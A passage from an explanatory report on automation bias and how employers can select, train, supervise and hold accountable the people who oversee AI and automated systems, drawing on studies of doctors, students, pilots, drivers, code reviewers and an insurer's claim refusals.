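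Both results may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. But an overseer who uses the software every day is in the Polish doctors' position, so a skill that would return if the employer removed the software is little help to her.

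Employers can check for erosion of expertise by measuring overseers' work with and without AI separately, and by scheduling periods with the software off, as van de Sande and colleagues propose. Both methods have a drawback, because staff work more slowly or less accurately without the software. But an employer that selects overseers for their expertise and never tests it again can't know whether they still have it.

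### What selection costs, and what it cannot measure

Testing takes little time. In the face comparison experiment, 17 of 95 students cleared the higher bar, so an employer with a similar pool would test five or six people for each one it appointed. At an hour each, the tests would take less than a day, for a gain of about 7 points that lasts as long as the person stays good at the job. It is harder to have five or six people to choose from, and other work for those who fail. A national passport office has both, but a small recruitment agency has neither. Selecting senior experts is a greater burden still, since checking software takes them away from the cases that need them most.

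A carmaker could do little to select drivers. It could make buyers pass a test before unlocking driver assistance, but it would lose sales, and other people could drive the car afterwards.

Selection is least promising for continuous monitoring. Attention depends heavily on the task, as in the air traffic simulation, so a candidate's score on one monitoring task is probably a weak guide to her performance on another. A short test also ends before performance declines. Even in face comparison, people get worse at spotting mismatches over a single long session, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*.

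Candidates also try hard in a test because they want the job. Uber's safety driver had passed her driving tests. A selection test would have measured her ability to watch the road, but her employer needed to know whether she would keep watching it during her shifts.

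## What training changes in professionals

A benefits office that can't choose its overseers can still train the ones it has. To catch an error, a caseworker has to check the claim, recognise the mistake and act on what she has seen, so

catch rate = share of errors checked × share of those recognised × share of those acted on

Suppose the software gets 100 claims wrong. A reviewer opens the evidence on 50 of them, sees the mistake in 40 and overrules the software in 38. Her catch rate is 38 percent, and a course can raise it only by improving at least one of these steps.

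Training for overseers comes in three kinds. General AI literacy training explains what AI is, how it tends to go wrong and how to question its output. System-specific training teaches the errors of the system the overseer works with, for example that it misreads payslips from people who are paid weekly. In failure practice, the trainee works with the system or a simulation of it while it makes errors, and then finds out whether she noticed them.

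System-specific training should mostly help the caseworker recognise errors. If she recognised 95 percent of the errors she checked instead of 80 percent, her catch rate would rise from 38 to 45 percent. Failure practice might lead her to check more often. If she checked 80 of the wrong claims instead of 50, her catch rate would rise from 38 to 61 percent. General AI literacy training might improve her checking or her recognition of errors a little by making her more cautious, but it might also lead her to check less if it raises her opinion of the software.

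### Forty-four doctors with wrong advice

The most direct test of general AI literacy training in professionals is a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues ran and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Every doctor had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which is more training than most employers are likely to give their overseers. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write instructions for them (prompting), and how to evaluate their answers critically.

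Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to see either ChatGPT's unaltered suggestions or a version with errors added to three of the six cases. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as detectable by trained doctors. Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in then marked the lists of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps.

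| | Sound advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three cases with sound advice, they got the leading diagnosis right in about 62 percent of the cases with flawed advice, since (90.5 + 62) ÷ 2 is roughly 76. The doctors who read the wrong advice probably did worse than that, because NEJM Clinician reported that only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses must have come from doctors who never saw the error.

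The trial shows that wrong advice could still mislead these doctors after 20 hours of AI literacy training. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone in the trial had received it. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points, the training halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 8, it increased the loss, perhaps by making doctors too comfortable with ChatGPT.

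To find out, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with sound or flawed advice. The trial would have to be larger than the Pakistani one. Judging by the uncertainty in that trial's main result, a trial with 88 doctors would more likely than not fail to detect the effect of a course that cut the loss from 14 points to 7. About 240 doctors would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A national health service could easily recruit that many.

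Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that wrong information from any source has this effect. Doctors also make worse diagnoses after a mistaken laboratory report or bad advice from a senior colleague, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial had no group that got the same wrong suggestions from a person or a textbook, so it can't show that the doctors deferred because the advice came from a machine. If any plausible false claim would have misled them, a course about language models addresses the wrong cause, and it might help more to make a habit of reaching one's own diagnosis before reading anyone else's. Even if the objection is right, a hospital that buys the software adds a new source of wrong information.

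The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so part of the 14-point gap could come from losing ChatGPT's good suggestions rather than from being misled. Two other experiments suggest that wrong advice is worse than no advice. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe a trial by Teng and colleagues in which 111 medical students answered 25 multiple-choice questions about patients. Students who read correct explanations from an LLM did no better than students without one, while students who read plausible but misleading explanations did worse. The misled students also tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recount an earlier experiment on how pilots handled in-flight icing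 with an automated aid. All of the pilots had learned to fly without the aid. It improved their decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in a way that contradicted it.

### What general courses do improve

A stronger argument for AI literacy training is that it helps people benefit from good advice. In another Pakistani trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors took a course on AI that included training on LLMs. Half of them could then use an LLM alongside conventional resources, while the other half had only the conventional resources. The 58 who finished diagnosed up to six cases each. Doctors with the LLM scored 71.4 percent and the others 42.6 percent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per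 case.

The paper concludes that the result underlines the need for AI education. This doesn't follow, because the trial had no untrained doctors either, and the LLM might have helped them just as much. An earlier trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* gives some reason to think it wouldn't have. In that trial, access to GPT-4 gave 50 doctors no measurable gain. They scored 76 percent with it and 74 percent without. One suggested explanation is that they wrote poor prompts, but nobody has tested this. The two trials also differed in more than training. Doctors without an LLM scored 74 percent in the earlier trial and 42.6 percent in the Pakistani one, so the Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve.

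In the trial with 60 doctors, the LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who could consult it. The doctors must have rejected, misread or never asked for some good advice, as the recruiters with the 85 percent system did. The 27-point benefit is still large, and a hospital might reasonably pay for a course that produced even part of it. But the benefit comes from better diagnoses when the software is right, whereas the AI Act assigns overseers to deal with its errors.

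General courses may even make professionals worse at that second task. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that after a tailored AI course, general practitioners and internists scored higher on clinical scenarios, thought AI was more accurate and felt more confident using it. The study had no control group, and the doctors who volunteered and finished the tests before and after the course were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Even so, the change in their opinions matters to employers, because a doctor who comes to think more highly of AI has less reason to check it. The tests did not measure whether doctors caught the AI's errors.

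One experiment with professionals did include people who had AI but no training. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also ran the recruiter experiment, and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70 percent of those who used GPT-4 without training and about 60 percent of those who used it after brief training in prompting. People who have just learned to get more out of a tool may be more inclined to accept what it produces. The result is a reason for caution about courses that teach only productive use, which Velasco and colleagues found at most companies, but it provides little evidence about courses on how AI fails.

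Such courses seem to make people more cautious in general, but not more discerning. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting an AI chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change, so they knew it had swayed them, but apparently not whether it had swayed them in the right direction. The study had no group that skipped the lecture, so we can't tell whether more students would have become less accurate without it.

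Scores on AI literacy questionnaires are a poor guide to caution. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of American adults recruited online, one group played the part of an LLM going through its training, while a control group used other material about AI. The role-players afterwards reported higher AI literacy, 55.2 against 51.4. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, by 0.43 points among the role-players and 0.37 in the control group, probably because both sets of material covered AI's limitations. An employer could therefore choose the role-playing course and see higher literacy scores but almost no additional caution.

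### A warning on the screen

The Pakistani researchers' next trial tested a change to what doctors saw on screen rather than to their training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 doctors for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Participants needed at least ten hours of structured LLM training, according to the trial's listing on Decentrialz, a website for finding clinical trials. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw a "nudge", a prompt meant to steer behaviour without forcing it.

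The nudge had two parts. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, so doctors would know roughly how much to trust it overall. The second was a rating of the suggestion for the case in front of them, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families. Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the suggestions (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

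All 72 doctors had training, so the gain came from the nudge. After the course, they still made errors that they could avoid when something on the screen drew their attention to the right case. But a traffic light that turns red beside a bad suggestion also gives a second opinion, so the doctors may have improved by deferring to three machines instead of one. The trial's errors probably also suited this method, because the researchers had inserted them by hand and the other three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models that learned from similar data may share it and show a green light, which would give a doctor who relies on the light even less reason to look. An employer that wants to use such a cue should first test it on errors that its own system has made.

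### Lessons about one system's errors

System-specific training starts from a common disappointment in research on people who work with AI. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) puts it as a conjecture about accuracy:

human + AI ≤ max(human, AI)

A person working with an AI system usually does no better than the more accurate of the two would do alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, scored 74 percent with a system that scored 85 percent on its own. To do better than either would alone, the person has to know which cases to leave to the system and which to decide herself. The paper therefore proposes a method that finds the kinds of case where the AI does much better or much worse than people, describes them in plain language, and automatically turns the descriptions into lessons. A hospital could use a method like this to tell radiologists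 that a new product is excellent on large tumours and poor on scans from one older machine.

An earlier experiment tested lessons of this sort, with mixed results. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), there were eleven kinds of case, and the AI was always right on some kinds and always wrong on others. Participants worked through nine examples, each from a different kind, to learn where they could rely on the AI. Compared with people who had no lessons, they became better at choosing which cases to decide themselves, but they also accepted the AI's answer more often when it was wrong.

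An overseer who learns where a system is reliable also learns where she can stop checking, so if she is wrong about where it is reliable, she may miss errors she might otherwise have caught. The lessons also carried over poorly to unfamiliar kinds of case. The trained participants were better at deciding when to defer on the nine kinds of case they had practised than on the two they hadn't, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while people without lessons showed no such difference. Real systems fail in more than eleven ways, and a developer may not know them all.

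Learning how a system works internally did not help either in *To Err Is AI!* (2024). Participants trained by debugging, looking for faults in an AI system with the help of explanations of its answers. This was meant to stop them from following the AI blindly or rejecting its good advice. The training neither gave them a more accurate idea of how well the system performed nor improved their choices about when to rely on it.

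These results are discouraging for short lessons, but longer ones might still work. Nine examples are very few, and an overseer with years of experience on loan files can probably make better use of a warning about misread foreign qualifications than someone new to the task. But the warning can help her only if she checks the file.

### Practice with a system that fails

The best evidence that training can make people check more comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), in which engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid's work by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two other small tasks, which gave them a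 reason to rely on the aid without checking it.

The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, then trained them for an hour with ten faults. For half of the students the aid detected all ten, and for the other half it missed two. Those students had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how many they had found. Then everybody worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

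| | Warned that the aid could fail | Warned, and met two missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did very little, since four out of five students who had only been told about failures missed the first one. Their position was close to that of a driver whose manual says the car may not detect a stationary lorry. An hour of practice with a system that occasionally failed helped far more, but the experiment had only 23 usable participants, and 18 percent of the practice group is probably two people.

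The difference had almost gone by the second missed fault, because by then the students in the warned group had met a real failure and learned the same lesson. In a hospital or on a motorway, the first missed failure may kill someone, so failure practice helps by letting people make their first miss in a simulator, where it does no harm.

However, practice with missed faults did not protect students against wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the final fault, 74 percent of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal shares in the two groups. Both groups had checked only about 60 percent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. The researchers report the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment of theirs, where trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the alarm was silent. People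 seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed.

Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways each can fail. That is feasible for an aid that raises alarms and suggests diagnoses. It is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which an employee may use to summarise a contract, work out a sum and find a precedent in the same hour. If the Berlin finding holds for chatbots, a lawyer who was caught out by an invented court case will look up citations from then on but may still accept a faulty summary.

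A later experiment by the same group shows why checking more isn't always enough. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students two days of practice on the simulation, including a test they had to pass, and warned them to cross-check every diagnosis. The aid then gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. At the end of the session, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one. Only 4.5 percent of the students who had seen the early failure followed this last diagnosis, compared with 20.4 percent of the others.

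The researchers stopped the simulation at that point and asked the students what they had seen. Their answers, together with the record of their clicks, show where the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis went astray:

- Six had not looked at all the readings they needed.
- Four had looked at all of them but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was much too low.
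- One had looked, could report the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

These failures correspond to the three steps in the formula for the catch rate. Six students failed to check fully, four failed to recognise what they had checked, and one failed to act on it. The four are the most troubling for an employer, because any record of their work would look correct. They had clicked on every reading in the usual order but had stopped taking in what they saw. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall what they had looked at.

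The early failure made students check more readings. But two students who had experienced it still followed the wrong diagnosis. The researchers did not report which step went wrong for them, so we can't tell whether practice with failures also helps people who look at the readings without taking in what they show.

Dietrich Manzey worked on these experiments and on the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit the cautious reading of that conclusion, because practice with failures reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

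The main limitation of this evidence is that the Berlin participants were students who had learned the task a few days or hours earlier. Professionals may benefit less from failure practice because they have often seen failures already, or they may benefit more because they know what harm a failure could cause. No experiment described here gave failure practice to working case reviewers such as radiologists or loan officers.

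### Whether the effect lasts

How long the benefit lasts matters as much as its size, since an overseer takes a course once and then works with the system for months. Reichenbach and colleagues followed the students' behaviour over four half-hour blocks. After the early failure, the students' trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as their trust recovered, they kept looking at 97.4 percent of the readings they needed until the end of the two-hour session, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had not experienced a failure.

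This result is useful because it means a person can keep careful habits after her opinion of the machine has recovered. An employer could not have learned this from a questionnaire about trust. But two hours is only a quarter of a working day. Uber's safety driver rehearsed emergencies with dummy pedestrians, then spent 152 hours with software that mostly drove well. By the time of the crash, the rehearsal had no visible effect on where she looked.

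None of the training trials covered here tested people weeks or months after their course. Ong and colleagues describe the longest study of AI literacy covered here, in which Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior medical students who used AI tools during 12 months of hospital rotations under senior doctors. Students who used the tools more later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy reported more critical thinking. All of these measures were self-reported, so the study can't show whether students caught more errors. It does suggest that AI literacy may grow out of supervised work at least as much as out of a course. The association was weaker for students with little experience of AI, the group an employer would most want to help.

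Without better evidence, an employer should assume that the effect fades and should repeat the practice. It can do this without taking people off the job by planting errors in their normal work. Training also goes out of date when the system changes. If a caseworker has learned that the software misreads weekly payslips, and an update fixes that fault but introduces another, the caseworker will be looking in the wrong place.

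### What employers can offer that drivers do not get

An employer can give its overseers all three kinds of training, and it has advantages over a carmaker in each. In general AI literacy, its main advantage is time, because it can pay people to attend 20 hours of training, whereas a car buyer will hardly read the manual. On the evidence so far, this is the least valuable of the advantages, because nobody has shown whether general courses help professionals catch a larger share of errors.

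Employers can base system-specific training on their own records. A bank that records every override and complaint has a list of the mistakes its credit-scoring software makes with its own customers, which no outside course provider could supply. The lessons should cover where the software is weak but not where it is reliable, because people who learned both in the 2021 experiment accepted more wrong answers. Drivers could benefit from similar lessons, as carmakers know a good deal about where their systems fail. But a carmaker can't make customers take the lessons, and it has a commercial reason not to dwell on the failures.

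Employment makes the largest difference in failure practice, because an employer can require it. An employer can have a reviewer check old files with known errors and then show her which ones she missed, much as airlines have pilots rehearse failures in a simulator. A carmaker could offer its customers an hour on a closed course with a car that fails to brake for a dummy, but it could not require them to come. A driver without such practice meets her first failure on a public road, without warning and at driving speed.

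For case review, such practice would need little equipment. The Berlin training took an hour and used ten faults, two of which the aid missed. A recruitment firm could build the same exercise from 50 past applications, as long as they included every type of error the software is known to make. They would also need to include correct outputs, so that reviewers don't learn to reject everything. Reviewers should write down what they saw in the file as well as whether they approved it, because the four students in Berlin who looked at the information without taking it in would have passed a test that recorded only their clicks.

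An employer with one hour to train each overseer would probably do better to use it for this exercise than for a general course about AI. The exercise would do little for a reviewer whose quota allows her eight seconds per file, because she would learn how to check but still have no time to do it.

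## Working conditions, supervision and incentives

A reviewer with eight seconds per file needs more time, and her employer decides how much she gets, what other work she has, whether a colleague checks the same files, and whether she sees the software's answer before forming her own. A carmaker can change the driver's task only by changing the car. It can make the system require a hand on the wheel or make it unavailable in fog, but it can't shorten a long drive home or provide a second person to watch the road.

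### Limits on workload

A workload limit leaves more time for each case and removes the reward for rushing. US federal rules set one for laboratory staff who read cervical smears, samples of cells that can show early signs of cancer. Readers may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread 100 slides over at least eight hours, which allows 4.8 minutes each. Someone who reads for four hours may examine 50. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each reader and reconsider it at least every six months.

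The rules add that 100 slides a day is not a performance target, presumably because a busy laboratory could treat it as one. The limit also cannot make a reader spend the full 4.8 minutes on each slide, and it can loosen when a computer helps. If the computer picks out the parts of a slide most likely to show abnormal cells and she looks only at those, regulators count it as half a slide, so she may read up to 200 a day. If the computer picks the wrong parts, she won't see the abnormal cells.

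Most AI overseers have no such limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. By April 2026 the average developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as AI-authored. The total number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

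| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by software | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

If the "before" figures describe early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment doubled. Her capacity for careful review seems to have been fairly fixed, and she seems to have handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment.

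It is less clear that the code got worse. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem with it. Automated reviewers may also have caught some of the faults people no longer looked for, and someone can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

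Evidence from other software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI most. For operators of fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent, but it had been only about 50 percent before these tools arrived. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects did not explicitly review most changes co-written by people and AI before closing them. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five AI agents it studied drew more comments than changes written by people.

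If He's company had limited the number of changes each person reviewed, it would have had to find more reviewers, miss its target, or let even more changes through without human review than it already did. An employer that caps the number of cases per person therefore also needs a rule for the cases left over, and approving them automatically would defeat the purpose of the cap.

### Breaks, rotation and second reviewers

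Breaks and rotation work by ending a watch before attention fades. Mackworth's observers became less attentive within half an hour and did better with breaks, so a control room that rotates people between the screens and other work has good reason to do it often. This requires enough staff to cover the screens, and moving someone from one dull screen to another helps little. Breaks also do nothing for complacency, so a pharmacist who has stopped opening the robot's packets will still not open them after a break.

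A second reviewer helps only if her mistakes differ from the first one's, as they did among the students who compared faces. Two people who watch the same automated aid may make the same mistake. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a flight simulator experiment in which crews of two were as likely as people flying alone to overlook a problem that the aid failed to flag and to follow the aid's wrong instructions.

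Some participants in that experiment had also learned about automation bias beforehand. They followed fewer wrong instructions but did not notice more of the problems that the aid missed. This is some evidence for AI literacy training, since the teaching reduced one of the bias's two forms.

Two reviewers can also do worse than one if each assumes the other has checked carefully. An employer can reduce this risk by hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second. That costs a second salary for the same work, and a manager under pressure may show the second reviewer the first decision to save time.

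### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

An employer can require overseers to record their own judgement before the software shows its answer. A doctor who has written down "eczema" can then compare that with the software's "Lyme disease". If she sees "Lyme disease" first, she may look only for signs of it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), a team led from Columbia University, tested this rule on skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The researchers asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose 12 photographed cases each, with an AI system that was right about 79 percent of the time. Some doctors, chosen at random, gave one diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion and another after. The others saw the suggestion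 first and later reconsidered with it hidden.

The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The two groups differed by two percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.57). The order did seem to affect how much the doctors depended on the AI. Xu and colleagues called doctors "deferential" if they gave correct answers only where the AI was right. Among doctors whose AI explained its suggestion in sentences, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when the suggestion came first. The study had eight groups of about 19 doctors, so that difference is three or four people.

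"Deferential" is also a misleading label. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5 percent of the photographs. On average, the AI was wrong on 2.5 of each doctor's 12. If those photographs were as hard as the rest, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would get all of them wrong with a probability of about

0.885²·⁵ ≈ 0.74

or 74 percent. The label therefore catches many doctors who simply didn't know the answer. This doesn't explain the difference between the two orders, because chance decided which doctors saw the suggestion first. But it does weaken another finding, that wrong suggestions barely reduced these doctors' accuracy. They had little accuracy to lose.

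Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. The rule is plausible and probably doesn't harm accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that it improves final decisions. It also removes most of the time the software was supposed to save, since the overseer must do every case in full. A caseworker with a quota may type a quick guess just to see the software's answer. The rule works best where she has a few minutes for each case and the software is meant to improve decisions, not speed them up. It can't help a driver, because the car is already steering before she could form a view.

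### Warning lights and coaching

Employers can also watch how their overseers work, and research on company drivers shows what that adds to an automatic warning. The drivers used ordinary trucks and pickups, so the research is about risky driving rather than oversight of automation. It is useful here because a carmaker can put a warning light in the cab but can't provide a talk with a supervisor.

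Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, fitted cameras and sensors to 315 vehicles at 20 sites of two US companies. In some periods, a light in the cab flashed yellow or red when the driver braked hard, swerved or sped. In other periods, drivers also had private talks with a supervisor, who played video of their riskiest moments. The researchers asked supervisors to hold these talks weekly with every driver who had a serious event. A control group had the cameras but no individual feedback.

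The results are odds ratios for serious risky driving. A ratio below 1 means that risky driving fell further from its starting level than in the comparison group.

| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Lights alone, against the control group | 0.86 (0.51 to 1.43) |
| Lights and coaching, against the control group | 0.52 (0.33 to 0.82) |
| Lights and coaching, against lights alone | 0.61 (0.43 to 0.86) |
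| After all feedback had ended, against the control group | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.60) |

If the groups had started at the same level and 10 percent of the control group's videos had later shown serious risky driving, these ratios would imply about 9 percent with lights alone and between 5 and 6 percent with lights and coaching. The study can't rule out a modest benefit from lights alone, but coaching clearly added something. The improvement lasted after the talks stopped, which none of the training trials described earlier tested for.

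An earlier study by Hickman and Hanowski (2011) is often cited for the same point. Bell and colleagues report that risky events in that study fell by 37 percent at one haulage company and 52 percent at another once the drivers had lights and coaching. But there was no control group, and according to Hickman's *Use of Onboard Safety Monitoring Device*, both the light and the managers' access to the recordings were off during the four-week baseline. Both then came on together, so the study can't separate their effects. In Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020), Andrew Miller of Virginia Tech said that monitoring systems "weren't necessarily effective on their own" and that behaviour changed when they came with some accountability. Coaching also seems to work better within a week of the event, as in a Virginia Tech study described in Heavy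 Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022).

Bell's study also shows how supervision falls short in practice. Supervisors at one site coached only 52 percent of the drivers they should have coached. The researchers discarded 16 percent of the videos because something blocked the camera's view. One of the two companies did not assign its sites to groups at random. The study measured risky driving, not collisions. NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute where Bell worked, still lists as an open question whether drivers who brake hard more often crash more often.

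The most important limitation for overseers is that the cameras saved video only when sensors detected a sudden movement. If a driver read her phone on a straight, empty road, no video of it would have been saved. Uber's safety driver was in that position until the last second. Similarly, a bank that looks at a reviewer's work only after a customer complains will miss careless approvals that nobody disputes. To coach overseers usefully, supervisors have to look at ordinary files as well as the ones that went wrong.

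### Accountability for accuracy

Coaching probably works partly because drivers know somebody will ask about what they did. Psychologists have tested whether this expectation reduces automation bias.

In another experiment in Skitka's report, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that told them when to act. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these, even though they thought the aid was right only about 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right 94 percent of the time.

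In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people do better when they must answer for their actions. Participants missed fewer events and wrongly followed fewer instructions when they were accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The researchers traced missed events to lapses in vigilance, and wrongly followed instructions to neglect of other information and a belief that the machine judged better. In a later test with 52 students, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students with a 60 percent reliable aid made more identification errors than those with an 80 percent reliable one, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

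Accountability had a weaker effect on professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in cockpits with computer displays, and holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance did check the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and it may only show that careful pilots feel responsible. Pilots also answer to their airline and passengers every day, so an experimenter's questions may have added little. An employer may therefore gain more from holding a new, bored reviewer to account than from doing the same with a conscientious expert.

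Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often makes people work harder but may also lead them to choose whatever they expect the person they answer to would prefer. For example, a loan reviewer whose manager is proud of the new software may follow its recommendations because she thinks the manager wants her to.

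The direction of the pressure depends on which mistakes she has to explain. Let p be the chance that the software is wrong about a file, as she sees it, a the trouble she gets into for accepting a wrong output, and b the trouble for overriding a correct one. If she thinks only of avoiding trouble, she overrides when

p × a > (1 − p) × b

which is the same as

p > b ÷ (a + b)

If wrong approvals and wrong overrides have equally bad consequences for an overseer, she overrides whenever she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. If her manager questions every override and ignores most wrong approvals, a wrong override might be four times as bad for her as a wrong approval, and she will override only when she is more than 80 percent sure. Having to fill in a form after every override has the same effect. She may then let through an error that she learned to recognise on a course,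 even if she did recognise it. An employer that wants her to use what she knows has to question wrong approvals at least as seriously as wrong overrides.

### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* treats organisations as one of three influences on automation bias, alongside the user and the design of the system. The American health insurer Cigna shows how strong that influence can be. In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica described how Cigna handled claims for certain tests and treatments. Software compared the treatment with the diagnosis and flagged any pair not on an approved list, and a company doctor then signed the refusal. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took "all of 10 seconds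 to do 50 at a time". The doctors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

One refused claim was for a $350 blood test, which had confirmed that the patient, himself a doctor, was deficient in vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

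Cigna disputes much of this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) said the process speeds up payments to doctors for common, fairly cheap procedures and uses no artificial intelligence. It also said that 94 percent of the claims in the process are paid automatically, that refusals make up less than 1 percent of all its claims, and that patients who used in-network doctors should not be billed. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reported Cigna's position that a physician reviews each refusal individually and receives at most 50 claims at a time.

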